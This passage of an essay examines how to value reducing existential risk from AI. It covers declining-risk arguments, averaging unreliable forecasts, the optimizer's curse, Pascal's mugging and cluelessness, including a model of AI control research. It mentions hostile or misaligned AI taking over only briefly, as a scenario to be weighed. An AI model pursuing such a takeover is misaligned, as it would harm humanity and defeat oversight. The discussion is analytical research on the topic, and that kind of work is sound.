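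Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds none strong enough. Humanity might become wiser and more united, but even a country with 5% of the world's people would have just twenty times as much at stake if it acted for everyone instead of only its own citizens. Richer societies might spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts this, but it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at about 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. A hostile superintelligence that could take over Earth could probably also reach Mars.

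He sets aside the most important argument for AI policy, which is that AI itself could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes the risk of nuclear war, which lasts as long as the weapons exist, from the risk of creating superintelligence, which might arise only once. If people survive the arrival of superintelligence, the danger from AI may be over, and a well-behaved superintelligence might control the other dangers too.

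Relying on this would require evidence that a safe AI stays safe as it builds its successors, and that it can stop anyone from building a dangerous one. Other risks would also have to fall. If AI became perfectly safe but war and engineered diseases still carried a 2% risk per century, the expected future would be only about 50 centuries. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* comes closest to providing the evidence needed. It lists ways people could make arrangements permanent, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, and leaders who never die. It doesn't express much confidence that these will happen, and any of them could also make a bad outcome permanent.

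The reply can still succeed without showing that a safe future is likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger ends after two centuries and leaves a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.69 centuries

which is 17 times its value if the danger is sure to continue. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues along these lines that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-zero future risk to be almost impossible. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, which its author describes as a subjective judgment.

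This is a good answer to anyone who is certain that the danger will continue, but it makes the value of prevention depend on another forecast that nobody can check. If the 10% were 1%, the total would fall to about 0.26 centuries. If the later risk were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the total would rise to about 16 centuries. The best evidence of long-range forecasting skill covers 25 years, but these probabilities concern whether civilization will be stable centuries from now.

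### Counting only people now alive

Most questions about how long effects last matter little to someone who counts only people now alive, because those people's life expectancy limits the benefit. Friedman and colleagues suggest comparing the years those people would lose with Tarsney's benchmark for public health work, which is 10,000 years of life per $1 million. If seven billion people each lost 40 years, the total would be 280 billion years (the critique gives 28 billion, apparently an arithmetic slip). That is 28 million times the benchmark, so a project to prevent extinction does more good than public health work if each $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 28 million.

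That comes to $2.8 billion per basis point. NunoSempere's median estimate for AI safety research was about a hundredth of that price, so if his estimate is right, such research is far more cost-effective than the charity. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 14 times too much to match the charity. It still passes an ordinary government's test because a government will spend millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, while the charity can save a child abroad for about $3,000.

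Later events that would cancel the project's effect hardly change this comparison. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, later catastrophes would shorten the 40 years each survivor expects by only about 4%. The important forecast is how much the project lowers the risk in the next few decades, and Tarsney's estimate of that reduction, *p*, would be almost two million times too low to justify the project.

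How long an action's effects last would matter more if people now alive could live much longer. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since without it everyone now alive will die of other causes. If superintelligence raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, as he supposes, a continuing 20% risk of extinction per century would cut that to about 340. Even someone who cares only about people now alive would then want to know whether the risk ends.

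## Expected value when the probabilities are unreliable

Every calculation so far has started from a probability, even if only to check whether it was above or below a threshold. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments, which can impose burdens people never agreed to, shouldn't use such figures at all. The two Princeton computer scientists don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies and private donors using the results.

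They say a forecaster can convince a skeptic by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing the probability from a reliable theory, or by showing a record of good judgment. They think none of these methods works for AI, and that a government therefore can't justify costly rules to people who reject the estimates.

### Past cases, theories and records

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers. The class is never perfect, but choosing a different one might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI risk, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

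In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a Metaculus employee argued that people often have to judge risks without close precedents. In mid-December 2021, the site's forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine within about a year. By February 11 the forecast had risen to 70%, while some commentators still predicted no invasion. The war began on February 24. This shows that people can put a useful number on mixed evidence without an agreed base rate. But wars are common and the forecasters learned the outcome within weeks, so the example is weak evidence about AI forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

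Another reader of the essay had a better reply. Suppose we learned for certain that aliens would land in 20 years, but knew nothing else about them. We would have no reference class and hardly any theory, but nobody would take that as a reason to do nothing. The reader made this argument even though they put the risk from AI at only about 1 in 10,000.

A good theory lets scientists estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have counted thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones happen. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain's, but that doesn't help them estimate whether people could control it.

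Few dangers that people create would pass this test. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses terrorism as an example. Researchers have a list of more than 13,000 attacks, and the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction over 50 years. If the line on a graph of the pattern curved down very slightly, the estimate would be a thousand times lower. Mueller and Stewart could still use a break-even calculation to judge spending to prevent ordinary terrorism, because they didn't need a precise probability.

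That leaves personal judgment, and the judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at participants' reasons and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

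They also doubt that a track record could show whom to believe. Two forecasters could both know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one would never go below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take roughly a trillion forecasts for their Brier scores to show reliably who was better. They conclude that a habit of exaggerating the probability of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

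This goes too far, because a habit of exaggerating small probabilities is easier to detect by checking only the events the forecaster gave a 1% chance than by using an overall score. If 300 such events each really had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen. If 1% were correct, there would be only a 5% chance that none would happen. Lee and colleagues used simulated events to show AI models exaggerating in much this way. But extinction doesn't belong to a set of 300 similar events, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has demonstrated skill at estimating it.

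Critics suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and in some circles a high estimate has become a sign of commitment to the cause. If governments must use someone's estimates, these critics prefer the superforecasters', citing research in which trained forecasters did better than specialists. In the 2022 tournament, though, superforecasters and specialists have been about equally accurate so far.

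### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is political. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans developers from publishing their models for anyone to download, it is asking the people who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative danger, and it owes them an explanation. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants the restriction, which is also why Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine reasons that estimates might be too low.

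Several readers pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", but this forecast of a policy's effect has no better track record than the hazard forecasts they reject. The Metaculus employee added that calling a risk negligible is also a forecast, and that people will interpret "negligible" differently.

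The political principle is also harder to apply than it looks. A company that builds an AI its neighbors think could kill them is exposing them to danger because it believes the risk is small, and reasonable people reject that belief too. Whether this limits the neighbors' freedom is a question of political philosophy that forecasts can't settle. The principle applies most strongly against bans and less against tax-funded testing or research, since governments routinely spend taxes on contested risks.

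Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The program that costs $100 per American and removes 1% of the risk is worth funding at both the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. It would be a waste at one in a million, so Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it unless it had other benefits. In effect, they would reject such a program on the basis of the lowest estimate alone. A government that doesn't want to do this needs a way to combine estimates that disagree.

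### The average of an uncertain probability

Suppose a government thinks the risk is either 0.1% or 10%, and finds the two equally likely. For a single choice based on expected value, it should act as if the risk were the average:

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.05%

If 2,000 governments were in this position, half of them facing each level of risk, about 1 catastrophe would happen in the first half and 100 in the second. That is 101 out of 2,000, or 5.05%. If perfect protection costs 2% of the loss, the governments would do better on average if they all paid for it. The money would be wasted in half the cases, but this doesn't change the choice because the governments don't know which half they are in.

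The average depends mostly on the higher figure and the weight it gets. With a 60% weight on 0.1% and a 40% weight on 10%, the average is 4.06%, although the government thinks the lower figure more likely. A 1% weight on the 10% figure would add 0.1 percentage points to the average, as much as a 100% weight on the 0.1% figure. So the government has to decide how seriously to take the most worried advisers. Some philosophers would work with many sets of weights at once instead of choosing one.

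A health economist argued in 2022, in an entry for a contest on AI forecasts, that averages like this are misleading. He surveyed 42 people from online communities that often discuss AI risk, asking about six steps to catastrophe, such as whether aligning AI would be hard and whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to take over. He then made 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, he took the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplied the six answers together. His headline figure was 1.6%. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%.

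That figure is a geometric mean of odds, where an event with probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The method multiplies the odds of the two forecasts, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability. For 0.1% and 10%, this gives 1.04%. The 2,000 governments would then expect about 21 catastrophes instead of 101, and would refuse protection that was well worth buying.

Mixing different people's answers also lowers the estimated risk. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a 90% chance, for a total risk of 53%, and another gives each a 20% chance, for a total of 0.006%. The average of their totals is 27%. If each step's estimate is instead drawn at random from one of the two people, the average total falls to 2.8%, because hardly any combination has a high estimate for every step. Mixing them this way would be reasonable if being right about one step made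 a person no more likely to be right about the others. But the two people probably disagree about all six steps for the same underlying reason.

The statistician Nate Silver made an error of this kind in 2015, as titotal recounts. Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the contest for the Republican nomination, and multiplied these to get about a 2% chance of winning it. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he seemed, so he is more likely to survive the later ones.

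The economist later compared the two ways of treating his respondents' answers.

| Treatment of the answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The choice of average matters much more here than the mixing. The geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several forecasters' opinions into one probability. In two large tests on past forecasting questions, it was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. But those questions had known answers, and nobody can check which method works better for AI catastrophe. Once someone has settled on the chances of living in a low-risk or a high-risk world, the arithmetic mean is the right average to use for a bet or a budget.

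The choice of averaging method can determine whether a program is worth funding. Combining the skeptics' 0.12% with the concerned group's 20% gives 10.1% by the arithmetic mean and 1.7% by the geometric mean of odds. If the $100 program removed only 0.02% of the risk, it would be worth funding only if the risk were above 5%, so the arithmetic mean would justify it and the geometric mean would not.

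The economist was right that an average leaves out useful information. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 and perfect protection costs 2. A government that is sure the risk is 5.05% gains 3.05 on average by paying for protection. A government that thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely also gains 3.05, but it would gain 4 on average if it could find out which was true before deciding. That information is therefore worth 0.95, nearly half the price of the protection. For this reason, the economist suggested spending much more on finding out which risk estimate is correct.

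An average of the risk alone can also mislead when a program works better in one world than in the other. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the problem is easy and 10% if it is hard, and the program removes 10% of the risk in the first case and 0.1% in the second. It lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points either way. Multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness, both 5.05%, would give a reduction of about 0.26 points, some 25 times too much. The government has to calculate the program's effect in each world and then average those effects.

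GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to settling on one adjusted probability and then acting on it however shaky the reasoning was. It argues that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of their reasoning. One good reason to hesitate is that a shaky estimate may soon change, so it can be worth waiting. Another is that the option with the highest estimate is probably worse than estimated.

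### Why the best option disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three programs all achieve nothing, and an analyst's estimates of them are as likely to be too low as too high, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. A funder who picks that program should expect it to fall short by that much. This happens because the program with the highest estimate is often one that the analyst overestimated by chance.

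The curse also biases choices toward the options people know least about. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal simulated a funder choosing among 30 programs whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the programs and 200 for the other half, the speculative ones. A funder who took the highest estimate chose a speculative program 93% of the time, which was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative programs saved nearly twice as many lives.

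In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky had used similar reasoning to oppose giving money on the strength of rough calculations. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to one with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. A beer-rating site he describes gets this result by adding ten imaginary reviews with the average score of 3.66 to every beer. Three five-star reviews then give a rating of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

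To evaluate charities, Karnofsky proposed starting from a prior, the value one would expect a program to have before seeing the estimate. For GiveWell, Dario Amodei worked out the formula for adjusting the estimate using this prior. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed (follow a bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

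Suppose a typical program is worth 1 per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. A rough calculation puts a new program at 10, with a standard deviation of 5. The weights are 1 and 1/25, so the adjusted value is

(1 × 1 + 10 × 1/25) / (1 + 1/25) = 1.4/1.04 ≈ 1.35

Nearly all of the apparent advantage is gone. A rival program with a lower estimate of 3 but a standard deviation of only 0.5 has an adjusted value of 2.6, so it is the better choice.

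### How strong the discount should be for AI

The size of the discount depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between programs. In titotal's simulation, the right weight for the speculative programs was 0.2 because their errors were twice as spread out as their true effects. If those effects had been four times as spread out as they were, the weight would have been 0.8, the same as for the well-studied programs. So rough estimates of AI safety work don't by themselves justify a heavy discount. Even a rough estimate is informative if the best such work does thousands of times more good than the average.

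For example, NunoSempere's median estimate for AI safety research was about $27 million for each basis point of existential risk removed. Suppose a funder would have expected $10 billion per basis point before seeing the estimate, and thinks the estimate could easily be off by a factor of eight in either direction. Prices vary by multiples, so the formula has to use their logarithms. The result depends on how much the funder thinks the true prices of such programs vary.

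| Typical variation in true prices | Adjusted price per basis point |
|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | $2.75 billion |
| Factor of 10 | $380 million |
| Factor of 100 | $73 million |

The adjusted price is between about 3 and 100 times the original. Even the highest adjusted price is slightly below $2.8 billion, the price at which preventing extinction does as much good for people now alive as the public health charity does. A funder who initially expected a much higher price, or who trusted the estimate less, could conclude that the charity does more good for these people.

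The shape of the prior also matters. Under the normal prior in the worked example, a program has less than one chance in a billion billion of being worth 10 or more. Suppose instead that 99% of programs are worth 1 and 1% are worth 10. The mean (1.09) and standard deviation (0.9) are almost the same as before. The table shows how each prior changes an estimate of 10.

| Standard deviation of the estimate | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, 1% of programs worth 10 |
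|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 9.96 |

When the evidence is very weak, the two priors give nearly the same answer. With better evidence, the funder who allowed for a few outstanding programs soon believes the estimate, while the funder with the bell-curve prior still attributes it to error. Critics objected to applying Karnofsky's argument to existential risk because the bell curve had almost ruled out very effective programs before anyone looked at the evidence. Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment doesn't defeat the case for existential-risk charities in general. He thought it defeated the case for those that relied on the size of the stakes and had no strong argument that they could make a difference.

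A funder also has to avoid discounting twice. Someone who lowered their estimate of AI risk because experts exaggerate shouldn't lower it again for the same reason. GiveWell already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from one experiment, and titotal thinks it would be a mistake to add a full correction for the optimizer's curse on top of that. Estimates can also share an error. If all the figures for AI programs assume a 10% hazard and the true hazard is 1%, the ranking of those programs may not change, but all of them will look too good compared with malaria nets.

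The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes between estimating the value of a selected option and minimizing regret over the choice, and finds that these can call for different methods. A government that has already chosen a program and wants to know whether it passes the action threshold needs an estimate of that program's value. If all the candidates are equally uncertain and start from the same prior, discounting their estimated values won't change which ranks highest, but it may show that none is worth the money.

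### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value has a different problem when the stakes have no limit. In a case that the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if he isn't paid. However unlikely the threat is, he can name a number large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

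Karnofsky's formula gives a reason to refuse the mugger. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger claims a value of *X* with an error of about *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the bigger claim counts for less. But this again depends on the bell curve, and on the error growing as fast as the claim.

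A simpler defense is to ignore any probability below some limit. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, notes that the Marquis de Condorcet suggested a limit of around 1 in 100,000, while the mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers 1 in 2 quadrillion. A high limit has strange results. If a factory's fumes gave each of ten million people a 1-in-2-million chance of dying, everyone's risk would be below Borel's limit, yet about five of them would die. The limit could instead apply to the chance that anyone dies, but then we would need a rule for which risks to add together.

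The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that the problem goes deeper than choosing a number. Suppose you can save a million people for certain, and someone offers you a 99.9% chance of saving ten million instead. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the lives by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 20,000 such trades, you will almost certainly save nobody, because you have only about a 1-in-490-million chance of saving a number of people more than 20,000 digits long.

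Anyone who accepts every trade of a slightly lower chance for a much larger gain ends up preferring a minute chance of a vast good to the certainty of a large one, which philosophers call fanaticism. Anyone who refuses one of the trades has to hold that, at that point, no gain, however large, could make up for a very slightly lower chance. The remaining alternative is to deny that if each option is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism partly because the alternatives seem worse. He argues that people who reject it may have to accept that which of two options is better today depends on facts they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt.

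All of these positions have problems. Monton's limit has few practical drawbacks, because hardly any real decision involves a probability that low. But nobody can justify exactly where to set the limit, and it would have to apply to actions that many people take together.

### Whether AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

Most estimates in this debate put the probability of the hazard far too high to count as tiny. Even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% is more than a thousand times Borel's limit of one in a million. Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is high, has said that people worried about extinction shouldn't argue from tiny probabilities of huge effects.

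But a single donor has a tiny effect on the hazard. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. At that rate, a gift of $1,000 has a 1-in-100-billion chance. Borel would ignore the chance from any gift under $100 million, while Monton would count the chance from a gift as small as five cents.

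It would be odd if the case for funding this work depended on who paid for it. A million people who each give $1,000 provide the same $1 billion as one government, and the work wouldn't happen if each of them ignored their small chance of making a difference. Greaves and MacAskill compare society's chance of success with the 1-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, a risk people sensibly reduce by wearing a helmet.

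The donor also doesn't need to count an astronomical number of future lives to justify the gift. With eight billion people alive, a 1-in-100-billion chance of saving them all is worth 0.08 lives, so the gift costs $12,500 per expected life saved. That is about four times the vitamin A charity's cost, but it isn't a fanatical use of money. The weak point is Greaves and MacAskill's figure, an untested forecast of how much spending reduces the risk. If the skeptics' estimate of the risk is right, the $1 billion would have to remove nearly 1% of it to match that figure.

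The argument comes much closer to Pascal's mugging when most of the value lies in the far future. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that a model of the future that implies extremely high stakes needs only a 1% chance of being right to establish high stakes in expectation. Thorstad replies that anyone can name such a model, such as one in which a dictator called Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. Most bold claims about the distant future exclude one another, so most of them must have very low probabilities, and a 1% probability needs an argument and can't be assumed as a safe minimum.

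Chappell answers that his numbers were only meant to illustrate how expected value works. He thinks the idea that humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger is far more credible than anything about Carol. He is right that doubt about an idea isn't enough to dismiss it when so much depends on it, but Thorstad is right that ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 1%. For example, titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and modestly gives a 5% chance that the one under Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years. Scientists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000.

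Each further assumption of this kind also makes the predicted benefit less likely. Suppose a project would be ten billion times better than its rival if humanity settled the stars, the danger from technology soon ended, and three similar assumptions held. If each has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is one in ten billion, which cancels the project's advantage.

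## Cluelessness about total consequences

Some philosophers argue that we may have no justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences, counting everything each will ever cause. They call this condition cluelessness. In that case, we would not have even a shaky estimate to discount and act on. The problem is broader than the ordinary disputes about whether a pause or a publicity campaign would backfire, because it applies even to actions that look plainly good.

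The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that every action has consequences stretching far into the future, and that nobody can foresee most of them. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates the problem with a story that a priest told about his predecessor, Johann Kühberger. As a boy, Kühberger had saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and he said that the boy he rescued was Adolf Hitler.

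### When the unknown effects balance

Even trivial actions can change who is born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilizes the egg. A different child is born, lives a different life and affects other people in turn.

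The number of people such effects reach grows with each generation, though some philosophers have hoped that the effects fade over time. Others have hoped that the good and bad effects cancel out, which Greaves says is very unlikely. Suppose an action is certain to save one life and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to save a life or end one. Those effects will typically add up to about 80 net lives saved or lost, so the action turns out better than doing nothing only about 50.4% of the time.

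The expected value of helping the woman is still one life saved, because the later effects average out to zero. Helping her could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. A person can know almost nothing about how things will turn out and still have a good reason to help.

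Lenman rejects this answer because it relies on giving possibilities equal credence when nothing favors one over another. That principle can produce contradictory probabilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single color, you could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one in ten (red or one of nine other colors). Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but doctors rely on something like it to interpret medical trials, and she thinks it clearly works for the two stories about the dictator.

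### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves is more worried by what she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when a choice between two actions meets three conditions:

- There is some reason to expect the first action's unforeseeable consequences to be systematically and substantially better.
- There is also some reason to expect this of the second action's.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

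Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Researchers have good evidence on how many children the nets save, but saving children may also raise or lower the total population, since parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign charity may also make governments less inclined to provide health care themselves. Any of these effects could be larger than the benefit to the children.

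Equal credences don't help here because the arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few lack the symmetry of the two stories about the dictator. Many choices about AI also involve opposing arguments that aren't symmetrical, for anyone who counts effects on the far future.

### Imprecise credences and the maximality rule

One response is to settle on a best guess anyway and calculate the expected value. Greaves allows that this may be right, but Mogensen calls it naive, because he thinks the evidence doesn't support any precise probability. The alternative is to use imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability functions that the evidence allows instead of a single one.

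Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, a program that prevents it completely costs 2, and the evidence is consistent with any probability of catastrophe from 0% to 7%. The program's expected value ranges from −2 to +5. Someone who settled on the middle of the range, 3.5%, would value the program at +1.5 and fund it. Someone with imprecise credences doesn't settle on a single probability, so they need another rule for deciding whether to fund it.

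Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which one action is preferable to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. The program is worse than doing nothing if the probability is below 2% and better if it is above 2%. Neither option is therefore preferable under the rule, and either choice is permissible.

Having no preference between the two options is different from being indifferent. If they were equally good, making the program slightly cheaper would make it the better option. But cutting its cost from 2 to 1 only changes the range to −1 to +6, so there is still no preference. The rule would favor the cheaper version over the original, even though their ranges almost completely overlap, because the cheaper version is better by 1 whatever the probability of catastrophe.

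Greaves also describes a stricter rule, which permits an action only if no alternative beats it on any function in the set. In this example it would forbid both paying for the program and not paying for it.

### Mogensen's challenge to longtermists

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to two charities. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Most effective altruists think the malaria charity obviously does more good. But if the long-run effects are far larger than the direct ones, and the evidence leaves their direction open, Make-A-Wish could have the higher expected value on some of the admissible probability functions. Someone who only wants to do the most good then need not prefer either charity.

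The challenge is greatest for longtermists, because the large future that makes their projects look valuable also makes the unforeseeable effects larger. Mogensen concludes that no compelling theory of choice supports effective altruists' usual priorities while also giving serious weight to the long term and accounting for how uncertain we are. He doesn't claim to have proved that the maximality rule is correct.

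Greaves and William MacAskill accept that credences may be imprecise, but doubt that they are imprecise enough to undermine longtermism. They think no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which work to reduce AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000 (quoted in DiGiovanni 2025, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*).

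If they are right, this work is better than doing nothing on every admissible function. That alone wouldn't show that it beats the malaria charity, which saves about 0.022 lives per $100. Their reply also excludes every function on which such work does more harm than good. That exclusion is a judgment about an effect forecast, and DiGiovanni disputes it.

### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks the problem affects every choice made for the good of everyone, in all places and at all times. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) divides the argument into three premises.

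According to the normative premise, we are justified in preferring one action on these impartial grounds only if we have reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. A sensible rule of thumb that favors the action is not enough.

The conceptual premise is that if our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no basis for expecting this idealized self to favor either action or consider them equal. The empirical premise is that our picture is this coarse for any two actions. It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

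The argument for cluelessness depends mostly on unawareness, which takes two forms. People haven't conceived of some outcomes at all, and they conceive of others only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over" could describe a future with no humans or one in which humans keep a small share of the universe. Which new possibilities people discover also depends on their interests, what they read and who they know, so the possibilities they know about may be a poor guide to the rest.

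DiGiovanni's clearest historical example is persuading people to eat less beef, which seemed good for animals until campaigners considered that people might eat chicken instead. Chickens are much smaller, so the switch could make more animals suffer. Greaves and MacAskill themselves give the older example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, with no idea how much good science would do.

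MacAskill answers that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so people can rely on the effects they can estimate. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one unexpected harm should change what we think about the harms still undiscovered, and that there is no reason to expect the good and bad effects to remain exactly balanced. If so, unknown effects cause complex rather than simple cluelessness. But a lack of exact balance doesn't show how large the imbalance could be, and a small one wouldn't outweigh a large known benefit.

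### An AI safety program that could go either way

DiGiovanni's example is research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they have dangerous goals. His model has four possible futures. In three of them, either rogue AI, benevolent humans or malevolent humans permanently shape civilization as it spreads into space. The fourth, "other", covers everything else. The value of the research is the sum, across the four futures, of the change it makes in each future's probability times that future's value.

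Suppose it lowers the chance of rogue AI by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 point goes to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans and 0.9 to other futures. If the values of the four futures are 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, in that order, the program is worth

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

If a future shaped by benevolent humans is worth only 0.2, the total falls to −0.0122. The program does good only if that future is worth more than 1.42, and DiGiovanni considers any value from 0.2 to 2 plausible. The table includes two more of the model's comparisons, which use different values for the four futures.

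| What changes | Better case | Net value | Worse case | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future shaped by benevolent humans | 2 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Effect on the chance of rogue AI | Falls 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Rises 0.5 points, at the expense of other futures | −0.0045 |
| Where 0.2 points taken from rogue AI go | All to benevolent humans | +0.0010 | Four-fifths to other futures | −0.0003 |

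The first row covers whether the program aims at the right outcome. The second covers whether it moves the risk in the intended direction. Control research, for example, could increase the risk by making AI companies complacent. The third covers side effects, such as a race that ends in war.

DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this illustrates the argument, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The model shows that the sign can change within these ranges, but not that the ranges have to be so wide. In the first row's worse case, rogue AI produces a future 3.5 times as good as benevolent humans do. A reader who finds that absurd can leave the case out of their set. The third row is harder to dismiss, because the program works as intended on rogue AI and still does harm.

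### Whether slightly better than chance is enough

People's judgments about which action has better total consequences may be good enough to act on if they are right even slightly more often than a coin toss. Gregory Lewis, who defends precise credences in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023), thinks they are right that often. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, he argues that people beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, and that judging which actions are better is a similar challenge.

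The argument works if credences are precise, as it does for any action that might help or harm. If the possible gain and loss are both a million lives, a 51% chance of being right gives an expected gain of 20,000 lives. A tiny advantage is worth more when the stakes are larger. The person choosing doesn't need to know why their judgment is slightly better than chance.

Forecasters need to know that they aren't wrong in the cases that matter most. If the possible loss from an action is 5% larger than the possible gain, a 51% chance of being right is no longer enough to justify it. A forecaster could be right about most actions and still do harm overall if the mistakes had much larger consequences.

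Imprecise credences change the result. Suppose the evidence supports any probability of being right between 45% and 57%, and that being right saves a million lives while being wrong loses a million. The expected gain then ranges from −100,000 to +140,000 lives, so the maximality rule gives no preference. To justify acting under this rule, the person needs evidence that puts the whole range above 50%.

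DiGiovanni denies that success at near-term forecasting gives people enough reason to trust their intuitions about an action's total consequences. Nobody has ever observed an action's total consequences, so there is no direct evidence that these intuitions track the truth. The forecasting record is weak evidence in their favor, but they may also reflect whichever possibilities people happened to think of. Explicit models also support conflicting conclusions, and DiGiovanni sees no principled way to weigh all this evidence. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni 2026), he adds that the problem would remain even if AI made people much better at forecasting several years ahead.

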